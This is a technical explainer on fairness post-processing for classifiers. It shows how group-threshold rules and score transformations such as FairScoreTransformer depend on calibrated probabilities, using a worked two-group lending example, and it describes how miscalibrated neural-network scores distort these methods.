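# Calibration assumptions in fairness post-processing: what goes wrong when scores are not calibrated probabilities

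## Scores, calibration and group fairness criteria

Fairness post-processing methods change the output of a trained machine-learning classifier so that its decisions satisfy a statistical criterion of fairness between groups, such as men and women or Black and white defendants. A classifier here is a program that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a defendant will be arrested again, from recorded facts about a person, called features. Other fairness methods alter the training data or the training procedure. Post-processing requires no retraining, so it takes little computation. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in the textbook chapter *Classification* that it is also often the only choice for someone who has a trained model but no control over how it was trained.

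Post-processing can work very well. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained about 11,000 models on six datasets, most of them from the US census. They took the most accurate model for each task and set a separate acceptance threshold for each group. The result matched or beat every other fairness method they could run, at every level of disparity in error rates. Their explanation is that standard methods probably produce scores close to the true probabilities on tabular data of this kind. Many post-processing methods need such scores because they treat a score of 0.7 as a 70 per cent chance. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text.

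### From score to decision

Most classifiers output a score S between 0 and 1, which is higher for people who seem more likely to have the positive outcome. The decision Ŷ is 1 (the person is selected) if S is at least some threshold t, and 0 (the person is rejected) otherwise. "Positive" only means that the outcome is coded as 1. In lending, the positive outcome is usually repayment. In criminal justice it is a new arrest, so "selecting" a defendant means flagging them as high-risk.

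The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose wrongly selecting someone is k times as bad as wrongly rejecting someone. For a person whose chance of the positive outcome is p, the expected loss is k(1 − p) from selecting and p from rejecting, so selecting minimizes expected loss when p ≥ k/(k + 1). If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. In the credit example in *Classification*, a default costs the lender six times what a repaid loan earns, so the threshold is 6/7, or about 0.86. These thresholds are for p, so they apply to the score S only if S is a calibrated probability.

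A post-processor takes a person's score and group and returns a new decision, or sometimes a new score. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) require the new decision to depend only on the score, the group and possibly a random draw. In practice, this usually means setting one threshold per group and deciding at random for people whose scores equal their group's threshold.

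### True probabilities and calibration

The true probability for a person with features x is

p*(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

where Y is the outcome. It is the share of positive outcomes among all people with exactly those features. Statisticians also call it the Bayes-optimal score, since no other function of the features comes closer to the outcomes in average squared error. It is relative to what the features record: add a feature, and the same person may get a different true probability. Nobody observes it directly. A model trained on a finite sample can only estimate it.

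The definitions are easier to check on a small example with two groups of 1,000 loan applicants. The features sort the applicants into three levels of true probability of repaying.

| True probability | People in group A | Of whom repay | People in group B | Of whom repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 400 | 320 | 200 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 80 | 600 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 380 |

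The base rate, meaning the share of a group with the positive outcome, is 50 per cent in A and 38 per cent in B.

A score is calibrated if, among the people who receive the score s, a fraction s have the positive outcome:

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, for every score s that occurs.

It is group-calibrated if the same holds inside each group G separately:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g.

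Real scores meet neither condition exactly, and several measures of calibration error quantify the gap. Multicalibration is a stronger condition that requires scores to be calibrated within each of many overlapping subpopulations.

If all 2,000 applicants in the example receive a score of 0.44, the score is calibrated overall, since 880 of them repay. It is not calibrated within groups, because it is too low for group A and too high for group B. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) explain that this matters in court because a judge has a reason to consider race when reading a risk score that means one thing for Black defendants and another for white defendants. Group calibration is a property of the score alone. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) stresses that one can test it without knowing what decision will follow, or whether there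 will be a formal decision at all.

Group calibration does not make a score useful. If everyone in group A gets a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B gets 0.38, their groups' base rates, the scores are perfectly calibrated for both groups but contain no information about individuals beyond their group. Pleiss and colleagues show that a group's base rate is the only constant score that is calibrated for that group, and that no calibrated score has higher error rates. A lender who accepted scores of at least 0.5 would accept everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

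The opposite failure is a score that ranks people correctly but misstates every probability, so accurate ranking is not evidence of calibration. Suppose the scores 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in the table become 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90. The order of the applicants stays the same, and so does any measure that depends only on order, such as the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random person who repays outscores a random person who defaults. But only 200 of the 1,000 people who now score 0.90 repay, and a threshold of 0.5 approves everyone.

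"Calibrated" has more than one meaning in this literature, which causes confusion. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score well-calibrated if each score value corresponds to the same outcome rate in every group, whatever that rate is. The inflated scores in the last example meet this definition, since 0.90 corresponds to a 20 per cent chance in both groups. *Classification* calls this looser property "sufficiency" and proves that the scores can be relabelled, in the same way for every group, to achieve group calibration. A method that needs probabilities can use such a score only after this relabelling.

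### Four criteria for decisions

Demographic parity (also statistical parity, or independence) asks for equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).

Hardt and colleagues object to it on two counts. A firm could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still comply, provided the percentages match. And when base rates differ, the criterion forbids perfect prediction: a lender with complete foresight would accept 50 per cent of group A and 38 per cent of group B, and so break the rule. They propose two alternatives that look at the outcome. Equal opportunity asks for equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group:

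P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

Equalized odds adds equal false positive rates, the rates at which people who would default get a loan anyway:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Perfect prediction satisfies both criteria. Their weakness is that they use the recorded outcome as a proxy for merit. *Classification* notes that when this outcome reflects past injustice, equalizing error rates against it does not help.

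Predictive parity turns the conditional probability around and asks what a decision means once someone has made it:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = d, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = d, G = B), for d = 0 and d = 1.

Predictive parity requires both groups to have the same outcome rate among the selected (the positive predictive value) and the same outcome rate among the rejected (the false omission rate). *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) uses this definition, while Chouldechova requires only equal positive predictive values. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) covers the other three criteria with a single formula and a single algorithm, but it does not cover predictive parity, which conditions on the decision.

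The table shows the results when the lender uses the true probabilities as scores and applies one threshold to everyone. A threshold of 0.5 accepts the top two levels, and a threshold of 0.6 accepts only the top one.

| | A, threshold 0.5 | B, threshold 0.5 | A, threshold 0.6 | B, threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 84% | 68.4% | 64% | 42.1% |
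| False positive rate | 36% | 22.6% | 16% | 6.5% |
| Outcome rate among selected | 70% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome rate among rejected | 20% | 20% | 30% | 27.5% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the lender accepts 600 people from A and 400 from B. Loans go to 420 of the 500 people in A who would repay, but to only 260 of the 380 in B. The scores are as good as the features permit and the threshold is the same for everyone, so the gap comes from the mix of people in each group. Nearly a third of those in B who would repay have the lowest score, compared with 16 per cent in A.

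Predictive parity comes closest to holding, but only half of it holds at each threshold. At 0.5, outcome rates match across groups among rejected people but not among selected people; at 0.6, the reverse is true. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019) prove in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* that a single threshold on a group-calibrated score cannot in general guarantee equality in either half. Thresholding discards information in the score, and the information lost differs between groups.

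Separate thresholds can satisfy the other criteria. With a threshold of 0.6 for group A and 0.5 for group B, the lender accepts 400 people from each group, which satisfies demographic parity. The true positive rates are then 64 per cent for A and 68.4 per cent for B. Also admitting about 22 per cent of A's applicants at the 0.5 level, chosen by lottery, makes these rates equal and so satisfies equal opportunity, though the false positive rates still differ slightly (20.4 per cent for A and 22.6 per cent for B). All these figures depend on knowing how many people at each score repay.

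### Calibration against equal error rates

When base rates differ, group calibration and equal error rates conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that if a score is calibrated within each group, the average score of people with positive outcomes and the average score of people with negative outcomes cannot both be equal across groups unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Calibration requires the scores in each group to add up to its number of positives. If, in both groups, x is the average score of those who default and y the average score of those who repay, the example population requires 500x + 500y = 500 in group A and 620x + 380y = 380 in group B. The only solution is x = 0, y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Chouldechova derives a similar result for decisions. With base rate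 b and positive predictive value PPV, the false positive rate equals b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × the true positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV, below 1, but different base rates, they cannot share both error rates unless the rule selects no one with a positive outcome. Her example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had called it biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were far more often classed as high-risk. The tool's PPV was about equal for Black and white defendants, but 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so some gap in error rates was unavoidable.

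The theorems apply when the same output must satisfy both calibration and equal error rates. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) instead requires calibration of the score and equal error rates of the decision made from it at a common cutoff. It shows that this is possible whenever some decision rule with equal error rates has, in every group, an outcome rate at or above the cutoff among the selected and below it among the rejected. The example population meets this condition at a cutoff of 0.5. The rule selects everyone in B at 0.5 or above. In A, it selects everyone at 0.8, 18.5 per cent of those at 0.5 and 4.5 per cent of those at 0.2. Each group then has just two published scores, equal to the outcome rates among the selected and the rejected, which are 0.75 and 0.29 in A and 0.65 and 0.20 in B. These scores are group-calibrated, and the common cutoff yields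 a true positive rate of 68.4 per cent and a false positive rate of 22.6 per cent in both groups. This approach has serious drawbacks, because the new scores no longer separate an applicant at 0.8 from one at 0.5 in group B, and in group A a few people at the lowest level get loans while most of those in the middle do not.

### When the group is unknown

Separate thresholds require the decision-maker to know which group a person belongs to. Xian and Zhao call this the attribute-aware setting, and contrast it with the attribute-blind setting, where group membership is unavailable at decision time. The blind setting is common, often for legal reasons. According to the FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* guidance for banks, US creditors may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, apart from listed exceptions such as compliance monitoring. *Towards Systematic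 Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025) notes that under European law, high-risk systems should be audited for discrimination, but the General Data Protection Regulation mostly prohibits collecting the sensitive data such an audit would need.

Leaving group membership out of a classifier's inputs does not make it neutral. Other features act as proxies, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives geographic location as a typical example. Many weak proxies together can identify the group quite accurately. If the features carry little information about the group, even the true probability given those features may not be calibrated within each group, because people with identical features may have different outcome rates in the two groups.

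Blind methods replace the missing attribute with a group predictor, a second model that estimates P(G = g | X = x). Its output is also a score and can be miscalibrated. Suppose the lender in the example sees only each applicant's level. The best possible group predictor then gives a probability of belonging to A of 67 per cent at the top level, 50 per cent at the middle and 40 per cent at the bottom. Because group A has 200 more people than B at the top level and 200 fewer at the bottom, a rule based only on level reaches demographic parity only if it accepts the top and bottom levels at the same rate. Richer features allow better rules to the extent that they reveal the group.

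Knowing a person's group is not enough to apply equal opportunity or equalized odds. These criteria compare people in group A who will repay with people in group B who will repay, and nobody knows who will repay when the decision is made. Xian and Zhao therefore need a joint predictor of group and outcome even in the attribute-aware setting, where the group is known and the predictor only has to estimate the probability of repayment.

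## Why fairness methods ask for true probabilities

Many pairs of thresholds satisfy demographic parity. The lender in the example could approve the 400 best applicants in each group, or the 100 best, or everyone. These rules differ in how many loans go unpaid and how many good borrowers are turned down, and the lender must know how likely each applicant is to repay to compare them. The calculation that finds the best rule therefore starts from true probabilities, and plug-in methods use the formulas it produces.

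### The best rule under demographic parity

Suppose a wrong approval is 1.5 times as bad for the lender as a wrong rejection. The cost-based threshold is then c = 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. Up to a constant factor, a loan to someone with true probability p of repaying is worth p − c, which is positive above the threshold and negative below it. The total over all loans is the number of borrowers who repay minus 0.6 times the number of loans. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) uses the same measure for pretrial detention, where p is the chance that a defendant commits a violent crime if released and c is the cost of detaining one person, in units of crimes prevented.

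Let d(x, g) be the probability that the lender approves an applicant with features x in group g. The value of a rule, per applicant, is

V = E[d(X, G) × (p*(X, G) − c)].

Demographic parity requires the average of d to be the same in both groups. A Lagrange multiplier λ turns this requirement into a charge on the gap:

L = V − λ × (E[d | G = A] − E[d | G = B]).

Write π_A and π_B for the groups' shares of the population. Each approval in group A then adds p − c − λ/π_A to L, and each approval in group B adds p − c + λ/π_B. Nobody's term depends on anyone else's decision, so the lender maximizes L by approving exactly the people whose own term is positive:

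- in group A, approve if p > c + λ/π_A;
- in group B, approve if p > c − λ/π_B.

The last step is to pick the λ at which the selection rates match. No rule that satisfies parity has a higher V than the resulting rule. This is because the charge is zero under parity, so V equals L, and no rule has a higher L than this one.

In the example, each group is half the population, so λ = 0.075 gives thresholds of 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 for A and 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45 for B. The lender approves the 400 people at 0.8 in A, and the 200 at 0.8 plus the 200 at 0.5 in B. Any λ between 0.05 and 0.1 gives the same approvals, because there are only three probability levels. Without the constraint, the lender would approve only the people at 0.8 in each group.

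Corbett-Davies and colleagues reach the same form of rule by a more intuitive argument. For any common selection rate, the best choice is to select the people with the highest probabilities in each group, which means applying a threshold within each group. They assume that no two people have exactly the same probability. When many people do, as in the example, the lender may need a lottery among those at the threshold.

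The size of each shift is λ divided by the group's share of the population, so the smaller group's threshold moves further. If group B were a tenth of the population, its threshold would move nine times as far as A's. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) explains that this is efficient because small shifts preserve accuracy, and the large group's accuracy matters most for the total. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) derives a result for any number of outcomes, and its two-outcome case gives the same shift.

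Finding λ is easy in practice. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) describes and builds on FairBayes, a method by Zeng and colleagues. FairBayes trains a model of p for each group, estimates the group shares by counting, and then runs a binary search over λ, counting at each step how many people in each group pass. The search works because the gap in selection rates moves in only one direction as λ grows. An operator who later wants a stricter or looser limit on the gap can repeat the search without retraining the model.

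### Equal opportunity, where the probability enters twice

True positive rates depend on who will repay, which the lender cannot know when deciding. But the expected number of repaying borrowers among a set of approved applicants is the sum of their true probabilities, so the true positive rate of group A is

TPR_A = E[d × p*, counting only members of A] / π_1A,

where π_1A is the share of the whole population who are in A and repay. The same steps as before give a charge of λp/π_1A on each approval in A and a credit of λp/π_1B on each approval in B. The charge now scales with p. Solving for p gives

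- in group A, approve if p > c / (1 − λ/π_1A);
- in group B, approve if p > c / (1 + λ/π_1B),

as long as the denominators are positive. Demographic parity adds a constant to each threshold, while equal opportunity multiplies it.

In the example, π_1A is 500/2,000 = 0.25 and π_1B is 380/2,000 = 0.19. The best multiplier is 0.038, which puts A's threshold at 0.6/0.848, or about 0.71, and B's at exactly 0.5. The lender approves everyone at 0.8 in both groups, plus 83 per cent of B's applicants at 0.5, chosen by lottery. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 64 per cent.

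| Rule | Threshold, A | Threshold, B | Loans in A | Loans in B | Repaid | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.60 | 0.60 | 400 | 200 | 480 | 120 |
| Demographic parity | 0.75 | 0.45 | 400 | 400 | 580 | 100 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.71 | 0.50 | 400 | 366 | 563 | 103 |

The value column is the number of loans repaid minus 0.6 times the number made. The earlier rule that gave both groups a true positive rate of 68.4 per cent also satisfies equal opportunity, but its value at this cost is only about 96.

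Equal false positive rates work in the same way, with 1 − p in place of p. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use an exchange argument to prove that group thresholds are optimal for that criterion too. Suppose a court detains ten defendants with a 20 per cent risk while releasing many with an 80 per cent risk. Releasing the ten removes eight expected false positives. The court can then detain 40 of the high-risk defendants without raising the false positive rate, and prevent far more crime. Their theorem does not cover equal opportunity. In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) derived the additive and multiplicative corrections for demographic parity and equal opportunity, for both exact and approximate fairness.

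*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) proves that, for a wide family of fairness measures, every rule on the Pareto frontier applies a threshold to the true probability, with a separate threshold for each group. A rule is on the frontier if no alternative is better on usefulness or fairness without being worse on the other.

### Substituting a score

Nobody observes p*, so plug-in methods use the classifier's score S instead. This is valid if S is group-calibrated, because S is then the true probability for a lender who sees only the score and the group. The derivations above then hold with S in place of p* and yield the best rule available to that lender. A sharper score would allow a better rule, but the group-calibrated score still gives correct costs and true positive rates on average.

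If a score is not calibrated within each group, the formulas still return thresholds, but those thresholds are not cutoffs on a borrower's probability of repayment.

Post-processing can fall short even when the score is calibrated. Xian and Zhao cite problems that Woodworth and colleagues constructed, in which the available models cannot represent the true probabilities and post-processing does worse than training with the fairness constraint built in. They contrast these problems with Cruz and Hardt's results on real tabular data.

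### When the lender does not know the group

If group membership is not an input, the lender has one rule d(x) for everyone with features x. The selection rate in group A is then an average over everybody, weighted by their chance of being in A. The same Lagrangian gives the condition

p*(x) > c + λ × [P(A | x)/π_A − P(B | x)/π_B].

The threshold now varies from person to person, and Menon and Williamson call it instance-dependent. If λ is positive, the threshold is above c for people who are more likely than average to be in A and below c for people who are more likely than average to be in B. Their group thresholds are the special case in which group membership can be determined from the features, so each person's probability of being in a group is 0 or 1. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the approach to several protected attributes at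 once, again with a correction that depends on the individual.

This rule can forgo many worthwhile approvals when the features are weak predictors of group membership. Consider the earlier example of the lender who sees only each applicant's level of probability. At λ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.93 for people at 0.8, 0.6 for people at 0.5 and 0.4 for people at 0.2, so nobody passes. The lender can do no better, because parity requires approving the top and bottom levels at the same rate, and the losses at the bottom outweigh the gains at the top. If the lender knew each applicant's group, it could make 800 loans with the same parity.

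For equal opportunity, the condition becomes

p*(x) × {1 − λ × [P(A | x, Y = 1)/π_1A − P(B | x, Y = 1)/π_1B]} > c.

The method uses the chance that someone belongs to group A, given their features and that they repay. The lender must estimate this from past borrowers who repaid.

Menon and Williamson turned the formulas into a simple procedure that fits one model for the outcome and another for the group, then combines them. They tested it on a German credit dataset with age over 25 as the protected attribute, using logistic regression (a standard model that outputs probabilities) for both models. At high levels of fairness, its error rate, averaged over the two outcomes, was lower than that of a method that builds the fairness constraint into training. Adjusting λ afterwards did not require retraining either model.

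### Three jobs for a score

Probabilities do up to three jobs in these rules, and a miscalibrated score causes different damage in each.

The lender loses |p − c| by reversing the best decision for one person. Menon and Williamson show that, for a rule without lotteries, the total loss from imposing fairness is the sum of these amounts over everyone whose decision changes. In the example, demographic parity changes the decision for 200 people in B with p = 0.5, at a loss of 0.1 each, so the value drops from 120 to 100. If the scores are wrong, the method miscalculates these losses and may pick a rule that is fair but wasteful. If the lender uses the inflated scores from earlier, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, everyone passes a threshold of 0.6, so demographic parity holds and the search stops at λ = 0. But only 880 of the 2,000 loans are repaid, and the value is −320.

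When a fairness method doesn't know who repaid their loans, it can estimate the true positive rate by counting each score as a fraction of a repaid loan and adding up the fractions. Errors in the scores therefore affect fairness itself. Suppose an overconfident classifier gives scores of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05 to people whose true probabilities of repaying are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. A lender who accepts people with the top two scores would calculate true positive rates of 96 per cent for group A and 91 per cent for group B, but the actual rates are 84 and 68 per cent.

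Some methods rely on this substitution entirely. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best accuracy any classifier could reach at a given level of fairness. The method's only inputs are each person's group and a "soft label", a probability in place of a yes-or-no outcome. For instance, it estimates π_1A by adding up the soft labels in group A and dividing by the size of the whole sample. The guarantee for its thresholds assumes that the soft labels equal the true probabilities. In a test with noisier soft labels from a logistic regression on census income data, the estimated minimum error was still below the error of every competing method, as it should be.

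A method doesn't have to estimate true positive rates from scores if it has data with outcomes. The lender can keep the equal opportunity formula for the thresholds but tune λ until the true positive rates match on past applicants whose repayment is known. The lender then uses the score only to weigh the expected gain or loss from each loan.

When group membership is unknown, a method uses each person's probability of belonging to each group instead, counting the person as a fraction of a member of each. In the example, each of the 600 people at the top level counts as two-thirds of a member of A and one-third of a member of B. These fractions add up to the correct totals of 400 and 200 because the group predictor is calibrated at that level. A predictor that is not calibrated can produce the wrong selection rates.

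The table groups several methods by how they use a score. LinearPost, by Xian and Zhao, uses separate predictors for the outcome and the group. FairScoreTransformer, from *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification* (Wei, Natesan Ramamurthy and Calmon, 2019), changes the scores themselves. The label-based thresholds come from Hardt and colleagues, who need a score only for ranking people and who measure error rates on data that includes outcomes.

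| Method and criterion | Prices decisions | Stands in for outcome | Stands in for group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected thresholds, demographic parity | Yes | No | If group unknown |
| Corrected thresholds, equal opportunity | Yes | Yes, unless λ is tuned on outcomes | If group unknown |
| FairBayes, demographic parity | Yes | No | No |
| Soft-label estimator, equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | No |
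| LinearPost, demographic parity | Yes | No | If group unknown |
| LinearPost, equal opportunity and equalized odds | Yes | Yes | If group unknown |
| FairScoreTransformer, equal mean scores | Yes | No | If group unknown |
| FairScoreTransformer, equalized odds for mean scores | Yes | Yes | If group unknown |
| Label-based thresholds, equal opportunity and equalized odds | No | No | No |

### FairScoreTransformer: changing the score itself

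Sometimes the final output is a score rather than a decision, so no one can fix a threshold in advance. For example, a hospital may want a risk estimate, or a hiring manager may weigh a predicted chance of success against interview reports. FairScoreTransformer replaces each score with a new one that is as close as possible to the true probability while meeting a fairness constraint.

Wei and colleagues measure closeness by cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimize in training. If a person's true probability is p and the new score is r, the expected loss is

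−p log r − (1 − p) log(1 − r).

The method minimizes the average loss over the population. For a true probability p, the expected loss is smallest when the score r equals p, so without a constraint the best score is the true probability.

Its fairness constraints apply to mean scores. Mean score parity requires the average new score in each group to lie within ε of the overall average:

|E[r(X) | G = g] − E[r(X)]| ≤ ε, for every group g.

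The version for equalized odds imposes the same limit separately on people with positive outcomes and people with negative outcomes. These constraints are linear in the new scores, which keeps the mathematics simple, but they differ from the criteria for decisions because two groups can have the same average score and still have different selection rates.

**The formula.** A Lagrange multiplier again turns each constraint into a charge. For a person with features x, the charges combine into a single number μ(x), the price of each unit of score. The method then finds the r that maximizes

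p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r) − μr.

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r) = μ, which rearranges to the quadratic equation μr² − (1 + μ)r + p = 0. The root between 0 and 1 is the new score:

r = [1 + μ − √((1 + μ)² − 4pμ)] / (2μ).

If μ is zero, the new score is p. A positive μ lowers the score and a negative μ raises it. For a fixed μ, people with higher probabilities still get higher scores.

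At μ = 0.5, the formula changes a true probability of 0.8 to 1.5 − √0.65 = 0.694. If the classifier is overconfident and gives the same person 0.95, the formula returns 1.5 − √0.35 = 0.908, so the correction shrinks by more than half, from 0.106 to 0.042. The formula treats extreme scores as strong evidence and barely changes them, because cross-entropy heavily penalizes any movement near 0 and 1.

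**The dual problem.** It remains to find the multipliers. Let h(μ, p) be the largest value of the expression that the method maximizes for each person. For mean score parity, the method chooses one multiplier λ_g per group to minimize

E[h(μ(X), p*(X))] + ε × Σ|λ_g|,

where

μ(x) = Σ λ_g × [P(G = g | x)/π_g − 1].

This is the dual of the original problem. It is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and it has only one unknown per group, or two per group for equalized odds. A standard algorithm, the alternating direction method of multipliers, solves it by alternating between a small calculation for each person and an update of the few multipliers. Each round takes time proportional to the number of people.

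When the group is known, P(G = g | x) is 0 or 1, so everyone in a group has the same μ under mean score parity. For equalized odds, μ(x) also contains p*(x), because p*(x) determines how much each person counts towards the average for each outcome. The fitting step uses no outcomes, so one variant from Wei and colleagues fits the multipliers directly on the new people it is about to score.

In the example population, the original mean scores are 0.5 in A and 0.38 in B. Exact parity requires μ = 0.324 in A and −0.324 in B:

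| True probability | New score in A | New score in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.737 | 0.843 |
| 0.5 | 0.421 | 0.579 |
| 0.2 | 0.157 | 0.263 |
| Group mean | 0.442 | 0.442 |

A threshold of 0.5 on the new scores approves 400 people in each group, which satisfies demographic parity. A threshold of 0.6 approves 400 in A and 200 in B, the same as before the transformation. The quadratic equation implies that a new score exceeds c when the original probability exceeds c + μc(1 − c), so at c = 0.6 the thresholds on the true probability are 0.68 for A and 0.52 for B. People in B with a probability of 0.5 fall just below their threshold. Wei and colleagues themselves warn that thresholding can harm the fairness guarantee.

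With the overconfident scores of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, the gap in means is larger, at 0.18, and the scores are harder to move, so the dual problem's solution is a multiplier of about 0.78. The new means are again equal, at about 0.42. But the strongest applicants in A now have a score of 0.85, above their true chance of 0.8, whereas parity on correct inputs would have put them below it, at 0.74. Mean score parity still holds, but the scores are now poor guides to who will repay.

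### What the consistency theorems assume

The longer journal version, *Optimized Score Transformation for Consistent Fair Classification* (2021), examines the effect of replacing the true quantities with estimates. Its theorems assume that the group is known, that no group is vanishingly small and that ε is positive. Most also assume that the estimated score converges to the true probability as the training data grow. Under these conditions, the transformed scores satisfy the fairness constraints in the limit, and their cross-entropy approaches the best that the constraints allow.

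For finite samples, Wei and colleagues bound how far the real gap can exceed ε. The bound for mean score parity contains no term for errors in the score, which fits the example above: the method can average its own outputs without knowing who repays. The bound for equalized odds has an extra term,

(1/η − 1) × E|S − p*|,

where η is a lower limit on the share of the population in any combination of group and outcome. In the example η can be at most 0.19, the share of people who are in B and repay. The overconfident scores are off by 0.15 for four people in five, so their average error is 0.12. The extra term is then 4.26 × 0.12, or about 0.51. Since no gap can exceed 1, a guarantee this loose is almost no help, though the actual violation may be far smaller.

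Wei and colleagues write that their method "translates the effort of ensuring fair classification into training well-calibrated models" for the outcome and, if necessary, the group. Calibration is a weaker requirement than the one in their theorems. The group-calibrated constant scores from earlier, 0.5 for A and 0.38 for B, cause no error in the fairness constraints, although the bound allows more error for them than for the overconfident scores because they lie nearly twice as far from the true probabilities (0.23 on average). This is because the new score depends only on the old score and the group, and for any such quantity a group-calibrated score gives the same averages as the real outcomes.

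The remark is right about fairness when the group is known, and the theorem's assumption is stricter than fairness requires in that case. Convergence to the true probability matters for the other guarantee, that no fair score would have been closer to the truth. Calibration alone is not enough to guarantee this, as the constant scores show.

### Evidence from tabular models

Wei and colleagues compared FairScoreTransformer with ten existing methods on ten random splits of each of four datasets: census income, the COMPAS data on reoffending, German credit risk and a survey of medical expenditure. For the scores themselves, the post-processing version was at least as good as every other method in nearly all cases, and it reached smaller gaps in mean scores. For yes-or-no decisions it was competitive, but on some datasets, notably census income, other methods could achieve smaller gaps in decisions.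 The strongest competing method, which builds fairness into training, had to train the underlying model almost 30 times on average, while FairScoreTransformer had to train it once.

The underlying models were logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. One comparison also used linear support vector machines, whose raw output is a distance from a boundary rather than a probability, so this output was first converted with Platt scaling, a simple recalibration method. None of the experiments used neural networks.

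These results therefore provide little evidence of how the method performs with badly miscalibrated scores. The paper recommends choosing an underlying model that gives accurate and calibrated probabilities, for example by comparing Brier scores (the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome). It notes as a limitation that a poorly calibrated model, perhaps one trained on too little data, may produce transformed scores that miss the fairness target, but it does not measure by how much.

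### More than two outcomes

FairProjection, by Alghamdi and colleagues (2022), extends the idea to problems with many possible outcomes. As Xian and Zhao describe it, the method also returns scores instead of decisions. Among all scores that satisfy the fairness constraints, it looks for those with the smallest divergence from the original ones. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a person with original probabilities p_1, …, p_K and new probabilities r_1, …, r_K is

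Σ p_k log(p_k / r_k).

With two outcomes, this equals the cross-entropy in FairScoreTransformer minus a term that does not depend on the new scores, so minimizing either one gives the same scores.

Both methods use the original score as the target, so if it is wrong, they find fair scores that are as close as possible to the wrong numbers. With many outcomes, more probabilities can also be wrong. Suppose a borrower's true chances are 60 per cent for paying on time, 30 per cent for paying late and 10 per cent for defaulting, and a model swaps the last two. A check of the model's top prediction would miss the error because the model is right about the most likely outcome, but a constraint on predicted defaults would start from a figure three times too high.

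Xian and Zhao raise a separate objection to such methods, which applies even when the original scores are correct. Keeping scores close to the originals is a different goal from making accurate decisions, so a user who only needs decisions may do better with a method that optimizes them directly.

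## How the scores of neural networks and language models depart from probabilities

The overconfident scores in the earlier examples distort everyone's probability in the same way. Real models also make errors that differ between groups and errors that cancel out within a group. A method that only ranks people within each group can still work despite some of these errors, but a method that compares probabilities across groups cannot.

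### Three kinds of error

The shared distortion produces scores of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05 for true probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. A stronger applicant still outscores a weaker one, whether or not they belong to the same group. The log-odds of a probability s are log(s/(1 − s)), which is 1.39 for 0.8 and 2.94 for 0.95, or 2.12 times as much. Dividing every score's log-odds by 2.12 recovers all the true probabilities. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, estimates such a divisor from data.

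Now suppose the model is right about group A but scores everyone in group B 0.1 too low, at 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The order within each group is unchanged, so a lender who picks the top 200 in each group picks the same people as before. But B's best applicants now rank below A's best, though they are equally likely to repay, and they would also rank below an applicant in A with a true probability of 0.75. If both groups had scores across the whole range, a score of 0.7 would mean a 70 per cent chance of repayment in A and 80 per cent in B, so no single relabelling of the scores could be correct for both groups.

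Checking calibration on the whole population can miss this error completely, as with the constant score of 0.44 from the first section, which is 0.06 too low for A and 0.06 too high for B. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) measures the error at each score as one group's outcome rate minus the other's, which is 0.12 here. It then combines these gaps into one number, giving more weight to scores that many people have and at which the groups are well mixed. Gaps in opposite directions cancel. If A repays more often than B at a score of 0.7 and less often at 0.3, the total can be zero even though both scores are wrong for at least one group.

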